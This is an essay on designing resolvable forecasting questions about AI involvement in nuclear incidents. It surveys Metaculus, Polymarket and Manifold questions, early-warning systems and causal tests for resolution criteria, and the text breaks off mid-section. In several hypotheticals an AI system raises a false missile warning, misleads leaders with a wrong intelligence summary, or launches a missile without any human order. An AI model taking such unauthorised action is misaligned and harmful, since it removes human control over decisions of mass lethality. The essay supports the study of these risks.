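# Designing resolvable forecasting questions about AI involvement in nuclear incidents

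## How a forecasting question is settled, and where AI can enter a nuclear incident

A forecasting question asks for the probability of a future event. Rules written beforehand, called resolution criteria, determine how someone will later declare the outcome, or resolve the question. The numbers and rules are meant to remove vagueness. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) note in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability of 0.1 or 0.9 depending on context, so whoever uses it can hardly turn out wrong. Warnings that artificial intelligence might set off a nuclear crisis have this weakness. Turning one into a question with a definite answer takes more care than it does for an election or an oil price, because nuclear incidents are rare, governments keep most of the details secret, and an investigation may find software in the chain of events without showing that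 it made any difference.

### Where people forecast

Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, collects probabilities directly. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, its headline number is the median of users' forecasts, with extra weight on recent ones. Any logged-in user can propose a question, and moderators choose which to publish and edit the wording. People can forecast from the open date. After that, staff try not to change the text, since a change could alter the meaning of existing forecasts. Nobody can update a forecast after the close date. The resolution date is an estimate of when the answer will be known, and only Metaculus administrators can declare the answer.

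A yes-or-no question on the platform can resolve YES or NO, or it can end without an answer or scores. In the last case it is labeled "Ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, and "Annulled" if the facts are clear but the question's wording or assumptions have failed. One 2022 question was whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv before the end of the year. Some clearly did, probably more than 100, but no good evidence of the number turned up, so the administrators resolved it as Ambiguous. They could not leave it open to wait for a clearer incursion, because the only possible outcomes would then have been YES and Ambiguous, and anyone who noticed could have forecast YES with great confidence at no risk. Such endings are fairly common. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the platform's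 historical annulment rate at about 8 percent.

Prediction markets get their probabilities from trading. On Polymarket, where people bet real money, a winning token pays $1 and a losing one pays nothing, so a price of 7 cents for YES implies roughly a 7 percent chance. Manifold works the same way with play money. Unlike on Metaculus, anyone on Polymarket may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and the proposal stands if nobody objects within two hours. A dispute starts a second round, and a second dispute sends the question to a vote by holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA. The whole process then takes four to six days. Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?* lists the four options on the ballot: No, Yes, Too Early, and Unknown, which splits the payout 50-50.

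That split matters for unlikely events whose outcomes may be unclear. Someone who expects an unclear outcome has good reason to buy a token at 7 cents, because it would pay 50 cents. So a price of 7 cents might reflect a 7 percent chance of YES, or a 5 percent chance of YES and a 4 percent chance that nobody can tell.

In a closed tournament, the organizers pick both the questions and the forecasters, usually for research. The psychologist Philip Tetlock published an early study of this kind in 2005, with about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. The best-known contest began in 2011, when IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, had five research programs compete to forecast more than 200 geopolitical questions and scored them for accuracy. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Each year it moved its top 2 percent of forecasters, the original "superforecasters",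 into elite teams. The organizers chose questions to which a reasonable answer lay between 10 and 90 percent, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The probability of an AI-caused nuclear incident within the year would almost certainly have been below 10 percent, so the tournament's results are only indirect evidence of how well anyone can forecast one.

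### The parts of a question

AI Impacts gives an example from the IARPA contest, in which forecasters had to say whether violence in the South China Sea would kill anyone during 2013. The event is a violent incident in a named place, the threshold is one death, and the incident can happen at any time in 2013. The word "kill" also requires that the violence caused the death, but this is easy to judge because people can usually tell whether someone died from a collision or a gunshot.

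A question about AI and nuclear weapons needs more detailed rules for settling it. An invented example is "Before January 1, 2030, will a nuclear-armed state raise the readiness of its nuclear forces because an AI system wrongly reported a missile attack, as that state's government confirms before January 1, 2035?"

| Part | What it fixes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What has to happen | A state reacts to a missile attack that is not taking place |
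| Threshold | How serious it has to be | The state raises the readiness of its nuclear forces |
| Causal clause | How AI and the event must be connected | The reaction follows from an AI system's wrong report |
| Resolution source | Whose word settles the answer | The state's own government |
| Event date | The time limit for the event | Before January 1, 2030 |
| Reporting deadline | The time limit for public evidence | Before January 1, 2035 |

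An everyday question can use the same deadline for an event and for reports of it, because a newspaper will report an election result the same night. A question about a nuclear incident needs a later reporting deadline, because a government may not admit to the incident for years. Suppose the alert happens in December 2029 and the government admits to it in 2032. With a reporting deadline in 2030, the question resolves NO, and forecasters who said NO are scored as correct even though the alert happened. With a deadline in 2035, it resolves YES as soon as the government admits to the alert. The drawback is that if no admission ever comes, forecasters have to wait until 2035 for a NO.

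### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts, who help people structure choices under uncertainty, check whether a question is well defined by asking if a clairvoyant could answer it. In Ronald Howard's *Decision Analysis* (1988), the clairvoyant knows every event and every measurable quantity, past and future, but has no judgment. The question must therefore be clear enough to answer without asking what its author meant, because the clairvoyant can't guess the meaning of a vague question as a friendly reader could. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, applies the test to forecasting tournaments, where a question passes if it resolves within its time frame so clearly that there is little room for debate.

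"Will AI cause a nuclear incident by 2030?" fails on nearly every word.

- "AI": Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe the software that picks out missile launches in today's early-warning systems as rule-based AI. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, calls such systems semi-automated. On the broad reading, a bug in old code written by hand would count. A forecaster who had only modern machine learning in mind ought to give a lower number.
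- "Cause": the clairvoyant knows everything that happens, but what would have happened without the AI is not an event. The author has to choose a test of causation and write it into the criteria.
- "Nuclear": this could cover weapons, power reactors, or a truck carrying radioactive waste.
- "Incident": the range runs from a detonation, through a launch or a raised alert, down to a warning that operators dismiss within minutes. The probabilities at the two ends must differ enormously.
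- "By 2030": does the year 2030 itself count? Metaculus steers authors away from "by" for this reason and defines "before 2030" as ending at midnight, Coordinated Universal Time, on January 1 of that year.

Some question writers avoid the causal word by asking about something observable. One question in the IARPA contest was whether Swiss or French medical teams would find polonium in the remains of Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader. Tetlock recalls that people with strong views read it as "did Israel kill Arafat?" and answered no. Polonium could have got there in several ways, and the best superforecasters worked through them. The teams did find evidence of it. Forecasters could make the same mistake with a question about whether an inquiry will report an AI system in the chain behind a nuclear alert, by answering whether AI nearly started a war.

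A question can pass the clairvoyance test and still be impossible to settle, because the test covers the question's meaning but not the evidence for an answer. The Kyiv question more or less passes, since a clairvoyant could count the soldiers, but it ended without an answer because Metaculus had to rely on the available evidence. Its standard definition of a "credible source" includes journalism, academic work and statements by responsible authorities, provided that no significant controversy surrounds the claim. A report that a government's AI had nearly triggered a launch would quickly become controversial, and the government would probably deny it.

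It can also be hard to establish that a question should resolve NO. Bosse and colleagues observe that a lack of reports is good evidence that a prominent event, such as an American attack on Greenland, did not happen, but poor evidence when the event is obscure. A nuclear detonation would be prominent, but a false alarm that a command center clears up in three minutes may not become public for decades, if ever. Metaculus annuls questions that have no clear mechanism for resolving NO, even when a qualifying event occurs, because forecasters would otherwise learn to lean towards YES on all such questions.

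Question writers can avoid much of this difficulty by asking about smaller, more visible things, but their questions then become less relevant to policy. Tetlock calls this a tradeoff between rigor and relevance, because the matters policymakers care about, such as another state's intentions, do not fit into a forecasting tournament as they stand. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* adds that rigorously resolving the most policy-relevant questions may take decades.

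### How a nuclear warning reaches a leader

NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications, the people and systems that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry launch orders. In the United States, the chain starts with satellites whose infrared sensors detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile. Ground radars pick up the missile some minutes later. Software uses these data to determine whether the object is a ballistic missile and where it is heading, and, as Mishra and Reiner describe it, passes the result to human operators for validation. If the operators believe the warning, senior officers brief the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. If the president does so, a coded order goes out to the crews. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so all of this has to happen in less time.

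American operators look for confirmation from two independent kinds of sensor before they treat a warning as a real attack, a practice they call dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust, while radars detect radio waves reflected off the missile. Sunlight glinting off high clouds can look like missile exhaust to a satellite, but it produces no matching radar track, and a broken radar doesn't affect the satellites. Confirmation takes time because the radars can't detect a missile until it climbs above their horizon. No physical lock enforces the practice, so a president could act on less evidence.

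When one kind of sensor raises an alarm and the other fails to confirm it, the system is therefore working as its designers intended. Criteria that count every such alarm would depend on events that outsiders seldom learn about, while hardly any events would meet criteria that require confirmation by both kinds of sensor.

The safeguard depends on the two kinds of sensor failing independently, and software that merges their data could weaken it. Mishra and Reiner report that NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, uses a system called Pathfinder to combine data from more than 300 sensors into a single picture. The data used to be held in separate systems, and combining them lets operators assess threats faster. But if one model classified both the infrared and the radar data, a single flaw in it could produce two false confirmations of an attack. This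 risk applies to merging sensor data in general, and nothing suggests that Pathfinder has the flaw.

### Three routes for AI

The most familiar possibility is a faulty warning. An AI system in the early-warning chain could mistake something harmless for a missile, or a harmless launch, such as a test, for an attack. Agahi argues that AI may be good at detecting launches but lack the political and military context needed to tell whether a launch is a threat. AI could also prevent false alarms. She notes that in 2024 the defense contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would reduce false missile tracks by looking at an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other tools might recognize a failing sensor, and technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. AI could therefore lower the total number of false alarms while causing a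 few new ones, and a question about AI-caused alarms would count only the new ones.

AI can also do harm without being part of NC3 if false information reaches leaders. For example, someone could make a deepfake (a video or recording altered or generated by AI) of a president announcing a strike, and the other side's leaders could believe it long enough to put their forces on alert. Checking for an attack with two kinds of sensor gives limited protection here, because the leaders fear what an adversary is about to do and there may be no missile to detect yet. An AI tool inside a government could also mislead leaders by giving them a wrong summary of the intelligence. Both cases depend on what a few people believed during a few hours, and records of that are among the last that a government will release.

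The remaining route is giving a machine the authority to launch. American policy rules this out. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, said in 2025 that a human will stay "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Mishra and Reiner write that most nuclear-armed states have policies that require human judgment and authorization.

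Such policies do not specify how much the human contributes. An officer who has two minutes and approves whatever the screen recommends is still in the loop, but a launch caused by a faulty warning is then hard to distinguish from an automated one. A state could also hand launch authority to a machine and keep the arrangement secret for decades without any launch, so a question's author has to decide whether the question is about the handover itself or something the machine later does with that authority.

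## What prediction platforms have asked about AI and nuclear weapons

No forecasting platform appears to have asked directly whether an AI system will cause a nuclear incident. The closest questions concern possible precursors, such as the use of neural networks in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or a government's promise to keep launch decisions under human control. Most of the rest ask about nuclear detonations from any cause, and some of those would resolve NO even if a missile launched by a faulty AI system detonated.

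### Neural networks in NC3

In September 2022 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, and Metaculus published a set of forecasts about AI, nuclear weapons and US-China relations. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) explains that IST staff imagined worst-case scenarios, identified the trends that would have to combine to produce them, and worked with Metaculus to turn those trends into questions. Nuclear and policy specialists supplied background. A team of Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their strong records and pays, estimated the probabilities. The published figures are unweighted medians. Metaculus usually recommends a prediction that gives more weight to people with better records, but everyone on this team was already in the platform's top 2 percent.

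The central question, asked separately about the United States and China, was whether the country would have integrated an artificial neural network into its NC3 by the start of 2028, judging by what credible sources had made public by the start of 2038. The ten-year gap allows time for secret information to become public, but the question can't resolve NO before 2038. Neural networks learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, so the old rule-based programs in today's early-warning systems don't count. This removes one of the ambiguities in the word "AI".

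"Integrated" needed a longer definition. The network has to be an essential component in one of eight tasks:

- planning or optimizing a missile's trajectory (two tasks)
- selecting, prioritizing or optimizing targets (three tasks)
- de-noising, which removes interference from a signal
- modulation, which encodes a message in a radio wave
- anti-jamming, which keeps a message readable when an enemy tries to drown it out

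A network still counts if it works alongside an older system, or if the older system checks its output. Networks in wargaming simulations don't count.

This definition is far more precise than "AI in nuclear command", but it leaves at least one hard case. Suppose a neural network cleans up a radio signal while an older program does the same job in parallel. The network is hard to call essential, because operators could switch it off and lose nothing, yet the definition expressly allows for networks that work in conjunction with older systems. An administrator would have to decide which phrase takes precedence. This case is likely, because the forecasters expected any early integration to take roughly this form, with de-noising or trajectory planning running alongside non-AI systems that could verify the results.

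The list also leaves out the task that matters most for false alarms, deciding whether a sensor has detected an attack. A network that labels a heat signature as a missile might qualify under de-noising if it also cleans up the data, but interpreting a signal is not de-noising. The list doesn't mention summarizing intelligence for leaders or authorizing a launch either. A network that plans the flight path of an American missile would be enough for YES, although it is very unlikely to cause a false alarm about a Russian attack. The question therefore measures the general adoption of neural networks in NC3, and its forecast is of little use for assessing the three routes to an incident described in the previous section.

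The medians in September 2022 were 20 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. The forecasters thought China was more likely to integrate neural networks, since its government has made AI a strategic priority and has fewer old systems to work around. China's median was still lower because each figure also includes the chance that the public finds out, which at least one forecaster put much lower for China. Both figures are now four years old and predate the release of ChatGPT by about two months, so they are not current estimates.

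The project's other questions covered the wider rivalry, mostly up to 2028.

| Question | Median forecast, September 2022 |
|---|---|
| When will the United States field an armed uncrewed naval vehicle? | September 2025 |
| When will China field one? | May 2026 |
| What share of high-impact AI papers will come from China in 2027? | 30%, up from about 24% in 2021 |
| Will China fight in contested territory, with at least 5 deaths? | 27% |
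| Will an air or maritime incident between US and Chinese forces cause military casualties? | 19% |
| Will China abandon its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first? | 5% |
| Will China conduct a nuclear test? | 8% |

Only the question about China's no-first-use pledge has a rule for what happens when leaders act on false information. It would resolve YES if China formally revoked the pledge or carried out a first strike, unless strong evidence showed that the strike was not deliberate. Wehsener and colleagues take their definition of "deliberate" from a 2013 paper on inadvertent nuclear war by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler. The attacker must have decided to attack "based on accurate information about the state of affairs". A first strike prompted by a faulty AI warning would not meet this definition, but Metaculus would still presume it was deliberate unless there was strong evidence of the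 error.

The question about contested territory shows that even a public event can be hard to classify when facts are missing. While looking for past cases to estimate how often such fighting happens, the forecasters debated at length whether the 2020 clash in the Galwan Valley would have qualified. The deaths of twenty Indian soldiers put it well above the threshold, but public information did not establish exactly where the fight took place or whether Chinese troops had crossed the de facto border. Some forecasters had a similar worry about naval vehicles, because they thought each country might already have fielded an armed one without anyone reporting it. The forecasters also generally believed that a Chinese nuclear test was more likely than their 8 percent forecast, which covered only a test that the public would learn about.

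### Promises that humans will decide

Metaculus had already tried a simpler approach in 2021 by asking what a government would say. The US Nuclear Posture Review is a public statement of nuclear policy that the Defense Department issues every few years. In *By 2024, will the next Nuclear Posture Review explicitly affirm that decisions* (2021), Metaculus asked whether the review would affirm that decisions to authorize the use of nuclear weapons "must only be made by humans." The question opened on November 11, 2021. The 41 forecasters gave it a 78 percent chance, and it resolved YES on October 27, 2022. According to Readly's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), the Defense Department committed that month to maintaining human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

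The question was easy to settle because the event was the publication of a document that anyone could read, and nobody had to establish causation. But the answer covers only the published policy, not how much the humans in the chain would contribute.

Metaculus also asked whether Russia would clearly and publicly affirm by 2024 that only humans can decide to authorize nuclear use. The final forecast from 79 people was 1 percent, and the question resolved NO. The forecasters predicted both governments' behavior well. But the 1 percent was their probability of a Russian announcement before 2024. It doesn't imply that they expected Russia to let machines decide, since Russia could have kept humans in charge without saying so.

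Timing can matter as much as policy for a question like this. Press reports before the US-China summit of November 2023 raised the possibility of an agreement on AI and nuclear weapons, but Readly reports that the summit produced no formal agreement. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never supplant human judgment in authorizing or executing a nuclear launch (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). A question about a Chinese affirmation with the same deadline as the Russian one would probably have resolved NO, but with a deadline one year later it would have resolved YES.

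The Posture Review question opened during Metaculus' *Nuclear Risk Tournament* (2021), which ran from June 2021 to March 2024. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, used the tournament to inform decisions about funding and policy. The organizers separated short-range questions, which had to close by the end of 2023, from long-range ones that would mostly resolve by 2030, 2035 or 2050. The short-range questions were meant to test calibration, meaning whether events that people call 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Metaculus temporarily made the tournament private to review its security, because of the gravity of the topic.

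### Accidents and mistaken attacks

A long-range question from the same month in 2021 comes closer to the causes of a nuclear incident. Nuclear questions often sort detonations into deliberate, inadvertent, and accidental or unauthorized ones. An inadvertent attack is one that leaders order because they wrongly believe they are under attack or about to be. An accidental or unauthorized detonation happens without a valid order. A launch by a machine acting on its own would fall into this last category, while an attack ordered because of a false AI warning or a convincing deepfake would be inadvertent. These questions therefore split AI's possible contributions between two categories, each of which also includes incidents caused by human error or broken equipment.

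Metaculus' *If there's a non-test detonation of a state's nuclear weapon by 2050* (2021) had 19 forecasters by November 2025, who gave a 10 percent chance that the first such detonation would be accidental or unauthorized. Metaculus' companion question, *If an offensive state nuclear detonation occurs by 2050, will the first* be inadvertent, stood at 21 percent among 21 forecasters at the same time. These percentages can't be added directly because the questions start from different conditions. If every detonation is assumed to be either accidental or offensive, the chance that the first would not be deliberate is 10 percent plus 21 percent of the remaining 90, or about 29 percent. AI could account for some part of that 29 percent, but neither question helps estimate how much. With about twenty forecasters on each question, a few people could also easily move the figures.

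Soon after the invasion of Ukraine, 13 Metaculus Pro Forecasters gave a stronger view about accidents. Metaculus (2022), a report on nuclear risk, presents their answers to eight questions about events before 2023. As of March 24, 2022, their median probability was 0.35 percent for a full-scale nuclear exchange in which the United States and Russia each launched at least 100 warheads at the other or its allies. They thought the most likely cause was an accident or a response to a false alarm, ahead of a confrontation that escalated step by step. They gave the same reason for their forecast of 1 percent or less for a Russian detonation on US soil.

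They based this partly on two incidents in the previous fifty years. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and in 1995 Russia's warning system picked up a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a possible attack. That rate is 4 percent a year, or about 3 percent over the nine months that remained of 2022. Even if the whole 0.35 percent chance of full-scale war came from false alarms, only about one alarm in nine would have led to war. The share would be smaller if tension made alarms more frequent. A question about such alarms would have been roughly nine times as likely to resolve YES as one about full-scale war, provided that people found out about the alarms.

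The forecasters gave an 11 percent chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in 2022 for any purpose, and they thought a political demonstration, such as a test meant to frighten NATO, was more likely than an error. None of the eight questions mentioned AI. The criteria for detonations that killed someone outside Russia counted deliberate, inadvertent and accidental ones alike, so a detonation caused by error, which the forecasters worried about most, would have been counted the same way as a deliberate one.

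At least one market has covered incidents that stop short of an explosion. Manifold's *Will there be a nuclear close call or accidental detonation before 2030?* relied on Wikipedia's list of nuclear close calls. It would resolve YES if editors added an incident from after the market's creation and it stayed on the list for two weeks without serious doubt that it had occurred. The creator planned to wait much longer before resolving NO, probably several decades, citing Vasily Arkhipov, the Soviet officer whose refusal to fire a nuclear torpedo in 1962 became public only in 2002.

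Only eight people traded on the market, which resolved YES more than three years before its deadline. Wikipedia is public and easy to check, but its editors decided which incidents belonged on the list of close calls, and they don't write entries with forecasters in mind. An AI version of the market would also need the entry to state what part the software had played. A NO resolution that comes decades later is nearly useless for scoring, and people who forecast low would wait far longer for their reward than people who forecast high.

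### AI as a reason for conflict

AI could also raise nuclear risk without any system malfunctioning, if one state threatened another to stop it from getting ahead. Metaculus has a question on this in its AI Warning Signs series, and Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* market reproduces the criteria and resolves the same way. The question resolves Yes if, before January 1, 2030, a state commits or threatens an act of aggression against another state explicitly because of the target's real or supposed advances in AI. The definition of aggression comes from United Nations General Assembly Resolution 3314, which covers invasion, bombardment and blockade. "Advances" include major technical breakthroughs, the purchase of large amounts of computing power, and even the intention to develop AI.

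The resolution criteria define threats in unusual detail. "Do X or we will attack" counts, but hints and promises to retaliate if attacked first do not. The person making the threat must be able to carry it out, which includes heads of state and military leaders but excludes opposition politicians and the press.

This is the most practical causal clause on any platform question described here, because an administrator can check a speech or a written ultimatum for the stated reason without having to work out the government's real motive. But governments lie about their reasons. The question would resolve YES if a state that had long wanted to attack its neighbor cited the neighbor's data centers as a pretext, and NO if a state attacked because of AI but spoke only of terrorism.

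Manifold's price was 59 percent in September 2025, with only 10 traders. I found no forecast for the original Metaculus question. The price is also not a guide to nuclear risk, because a single explicit threat of a conventional blockade would be enough to resolve the question Yes.

The remaining question of this kind links nuclear weapons to AGI (artificial general intelligence), usually meaning a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. On July 22, 2024, will_aldred (2024) asked Metaculus users, *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* By late October 2025, 34 forecasters put the probability at 30 percent. Deterrence holds as long as states refrain from attacking because they fear nuclear retaliation. It could stop holding without any incident, for example if AI made it possible to find and destroy all of a rival's missiles at once. A companion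 question asked whether a third world war would happen within five years of AGI, and 60 forecasters put that at 8 percent on the same date. Although the forecasters differed, the two numbers suggest that people were thinking mainly of a change in the military balance.

The deterrence question is due to close on January 1, 2036. In June 2026 the median date on Metaculus for the first general AI system was February 2033, and five years after that is February 2038. Metaculus can move a resolution date, but if the median is about right, nobody will know the answer when the question closes.

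### How ordinary nuclear questions would treat an AI fault

Most nuclear questions are about a detonation, and they would still have to be resolved if AI caused one. Suppose a fault in one state's AI-controlled launch system fires a single missile at another state without any human order, and the warhead explodes over a city and kills thousands of people. Whether a question resolves YES would then depend on a few words that its author may have written without thinking of AI.

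Polymarket has the simplest rules. Its *Nuclear weapon detonation by December 31*, which runs from December 17, 2025 to the end of 2026, resolves YES on any nuclear explosion on Earth or in space, including tests and accidents. A weapon that fails to explode does not count. *Nuclear weapon detonation in 2025?* had the same rules and 6,173 traders. Polymarket also used the wording in a combined market for 2025 that a US-Iran nuclear deal or a racial slur from Donald Trump could also settle. The company has removed at least one detonation market for 2026 from its site, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026*.

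On Manifold, where any user can write a market, the rules vary much more. *Will a nuclear weapon be detonated by end of 2023?* counted deliberate, inadvertent and accidental detonations alike. *Nuclear weapon used offensively in 2026* requires a deliberate detonation and explicitly excludes accidents, and *Nuclear war in next 5 years?* requires an act of war with at least one death. *When will the next attack by a nuclear weapon take place?* counts an accident if the weapon lands outside the country that launched it, and also counts an attempted attack that missile defenses stop. *Will any Nuclear weapons be used by the US till 2027?* covers American detonations "in combat or testing", which excludes accidental launches.

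The Metaculus questions differ in the same ways. *Will a nuclear weapon detonation kill at least 10 people in 2024?* (Metaculus, 2024) depends on the death toll. *Will there be at least 1 fatality due to accidental or unauthorised* (Metaculus, 2021) covers detonations by 2024 but leaves out deliberate attacks. *Will a nuclear weapon be detonated as an act of war* (tetraspace, 2020) has a 2050 deadline. A newer Metaculus question covers any non-test detonation before 2027, 2028 or 2030.

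The table applies each set of rules to the imagined launch, assuming it happened within the question's period. The last column differs only in that the other state's defenses shoot the missile down before it explodes. For the market on US weapons, the missile is American.

| Question | Latest forecast found | Warhead explodes abroad | Defenses stop the missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket: any detonation, to end of 2026 | No price found; 365 traders | YES | NO |
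| Manifold: any detonation, to end of 2023 | Resolved NO; 301 traders | YES | NO |
| Manifold: offensive use in 2026 | 2%, May 2026; 53 traders | NO | NO |
| Manifold: nuclear war, July 2025 to July 2030 | 10%, October 2025; 22 traders | NO | NO |
| Manifold: date of the next nuclear attack | Spread over many dates; 5 traders | YES | Probably YES |
| Manifold: US use in combat or testing, to end of 2026 | 9%, March 2026; 21 traders | Unclear | NO |
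| tetraspace: act of war by 2050 | 25%, November 2025; 501 forecasters | Depends on "act of war" | Probably NO |
| Metaculus: at least 10 deaths in 2024 | 0.1% at close, then resolved NO; 960 forecasters | YES | NO |
| Metaculus: death from an accidental or unauthorized detonation by 2024 | 0.1% at close, then resolved NO; 132 forecasters | YES | NO |
| Metaculus: non-test detonation before 2027, 2028, 2030 | 2%, 3%, 5%, June 2026; 31 forecasters | YES | NO |

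The Manifold market on offensive use excludes both accidental detonations and retaliation for an earlier nuclear attack, which leaves a gap its author surely didn't intend. If the city's government took the accident for an attack and fired back, a literal reader could still resolve the market NO at the end of the year, even if thousands of warheads followed, each in response to an earlier one. The five-year market on nuclear war handles this case better. The accidental launch wouldn't count, but the retaliation would resolve the market YES, because firing back would be an act of war and people would die.

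The phrase "act of war" is itself hard to apply when no person ordered the launch. The state that lost a city would probably call the launch an act of war, while the launching state would call it a malfunction, and both could be sincere. A Metaculus administrator resolving the question that runs to 2050 might have to choose between those accounts within days of the explosion, when few people outside the launching state could know what the software had done.

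If an AI launched a nuclear missile by mistake and defenses intercepted it, probably only one of these questions could resolve YES. The launch would be among the most alarming events of the nuclear age, and the interception would have nothing to do with what went wrong in the launch system. Even the one exception might resolve NO, because its rule covers intercepted "attempted nuclear attacks" and a launch nobody ordered may not count as an attempt.

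The available forecasts can't be used to estimate the risk of accidents by subtracting the probability for a question that excludes them from the probability for one that includes them. Metaculus forecasters gave 5 percent in June 2026 for any non-test detonation before 2030. Manifold traders gave 10 percent in October 2025 for a narrower event, a fatal act of war, over a period that ends only six months later. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives accidents a probability of minus 5 percent. The differences between small groups of forecasters, and between the dates on which they answered, are larger than the accident risk being estimated. Even within Metaculus, 176 forecasters in November 2025 put the chance of a non-test detonation before 2035 at 25 percent, the same figure a larger group gave for an act of war by 2050.

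### Other platforms and the 2026 question lists

Brief searches of three other platforms found no question about both AI and nuclear weapons, though one may exist, since old or little-used questions are hard to find. The platforms were the RAND Forecasting Initiative (formerly INFER), which the RAND Corporation runs for policymakers; Good Judgment Open, a public site from the company that grew out of Tetlock's project; and Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet real money on events. The searches did find one nuclear question, in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, on whether North Korea would conduct a nuclear test within six months. The consensus on December 13, 2025 was 1 percent, from 33 forecasts.

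Metaculus had many questions about AI and many about nuclear weapons in June 2026, but none that combined the two turned up. Its nuclear questions included whether a new state would acquire nuclear weapons by 2030, given a 55 percent chance, and whether the world would have more than 20,000 nuclear weapons by then, given a 2.5 percent chance. The AI questions on view covered benchmark scores, chip smuggling, the nationalization of AI companies and whether an AI-created song would reach the Billboard Hot 100.

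The question that came closest to covering both AI and nuclear weapons was an older one in the platform's Ragnarök series. Forecasters estimate the probability that, if a global catastrophe occurs, an AI failure will have been responsible. In June 2026, the forecast from 468 people was 25 percent. If a false warning from an AI system started a nuclear war, someone would have to decide whether to count it as an AI catastrophe or a nuclear one.

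## Telling AI-caused from AI-touched events in the resolution criteria

Deciding whether a nuclear war was also an AI catastrophe requires a rule about causes. Most future nuclear incidents will probably be AI-touched, meaning that an AI system was present or in use somewhere in the chain of events. Fewer will be AI-caused, meaning that they would not have happened without an AI system's output or action. How many count as AI-caused depends on how the resolution criteria define causation.

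A hypothetical false alert can help compare the clauses a question writer could choose. Warning software misidentifies sunlight on a cloud as a missile launch. An officer passes the warning on, and the government raises the readiness of its nuclear forces for an hour before it discovers the mistake.

### Presence and reliance

The loosest clause requires only that AI was present. It would count the invented alert, but also an alert that a broken radar set off while AI software was running elsewhere in the warning system, and one in which the AI correctly reported no missile and the officers overruled it. If AI includes the rule-based software in today's missile-warning systems, as it does for Mishra and Reiner, nearly every American false alarm would resolve the question YES, and forecasters would in effect be estimating how often false alarms of any kind become public. The clause can also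 be too narrow. If the AI has to be part of the nuclear command system, a deepfake that a stranger posts online doesn't qualify, even if it was the only reason for the alert.

*Understanding AI Harms*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, uses a phone call to show the difference between AI being present in an event and AI causing it. A child dials a random number on a phone with a built-in AI assistant, and the call turns out to be expensive. The phone contained AI, but the assistant did nothing to bring about the call.

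A stricter clause requires that somebody relied on the AI's output. It excludes the cases of the broken radar and the overruled AI, but it still counts decisions that people would have made anyway. If an AI system and an ordinary radar both report a missile and the officer believes both, the officer has relied on the AI, even though the radar alone might have been convincing enough. The clause also misses errors of omission. If an AI filter discards the one sensor reading that would have exposed the false alarm, the officer never sees any output from the filter and so can't have relied on it.

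A question writer who makes reliance on AI the test also has to specify whether people must know they are relying on AI. A general may read an intelligence summary without knowing that a chatbot wrote it.

### The but-for test

The but-for test counts AI as a cause if the event would not have happened without it. Manifold user Oleg Eterevsky used this test in the market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, which counts each death as $10 million, so 100 deaths are enough. The incident must be a "direct consequence of the AI's decisions, actions or output" and must be one that would not have happened without the AI's involvement.

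In comments under the market, Eterevsky applies the test by comparing the AI with whatever people would have used in its place. He would not count an attack in which terrorists used ChatGPT to build an ordinary bomb that they could have built from a manual, but he would count one if the chatbot invented a new type of bomb that made a much bigger explosion possible. The market's description makes the same comparison in its example of an unintended strike by AI-led military hardware, which counts only if it would not have happened with people directing the hardware.

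For the invented alert, "without the AI" could mean three things. If nothing replaces the software, nobody reads the satellite data, and almost any alarm that passed through the software is AI-caused. If the older software is still running, only the alarms it would not have raised are AI-caused. If the same AI gives the correct answer, every alarm that began with an AI error is AI-caused, even where the older software would have made the same mistake. The comparison with a correct answer is probably closest to what people mean when they say that AI caused an alarm. A government deciding whether to install the new software would care more about the comparison with the older software.

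The test also fails when there are two sufficient causes. Suppose one AI system misreads the infrared data, another misreads the radar data, and either warning would have been enough for the government to raise readiness. The alert would still have happened without either one of the systems, so neither is a but-for cause on its own, even though both made errors. A question writer can avoid this by applying the test to all the AI systems in the chain together.

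The test can also be too broad, because distant causes pass it. If an AI scheduling tool put a nervous officer on the night shift, and a calmer colleague would have dismissed the warning, then the alert would not have happened without the tool. Eterevsky presumably used the word "direct" to exclude cases like this, though he doesn't define it.

### Proximate cause

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 forecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 percent of humans within a five-year period, by 2030, 2050 or 2100. One set of resolution rules almost certainly belongs to that question, because it has the same threshold and dates and starts in June 2022, when the tournament opened. It counts deaths of which nuclear weapons are the "direct or proximate cause".

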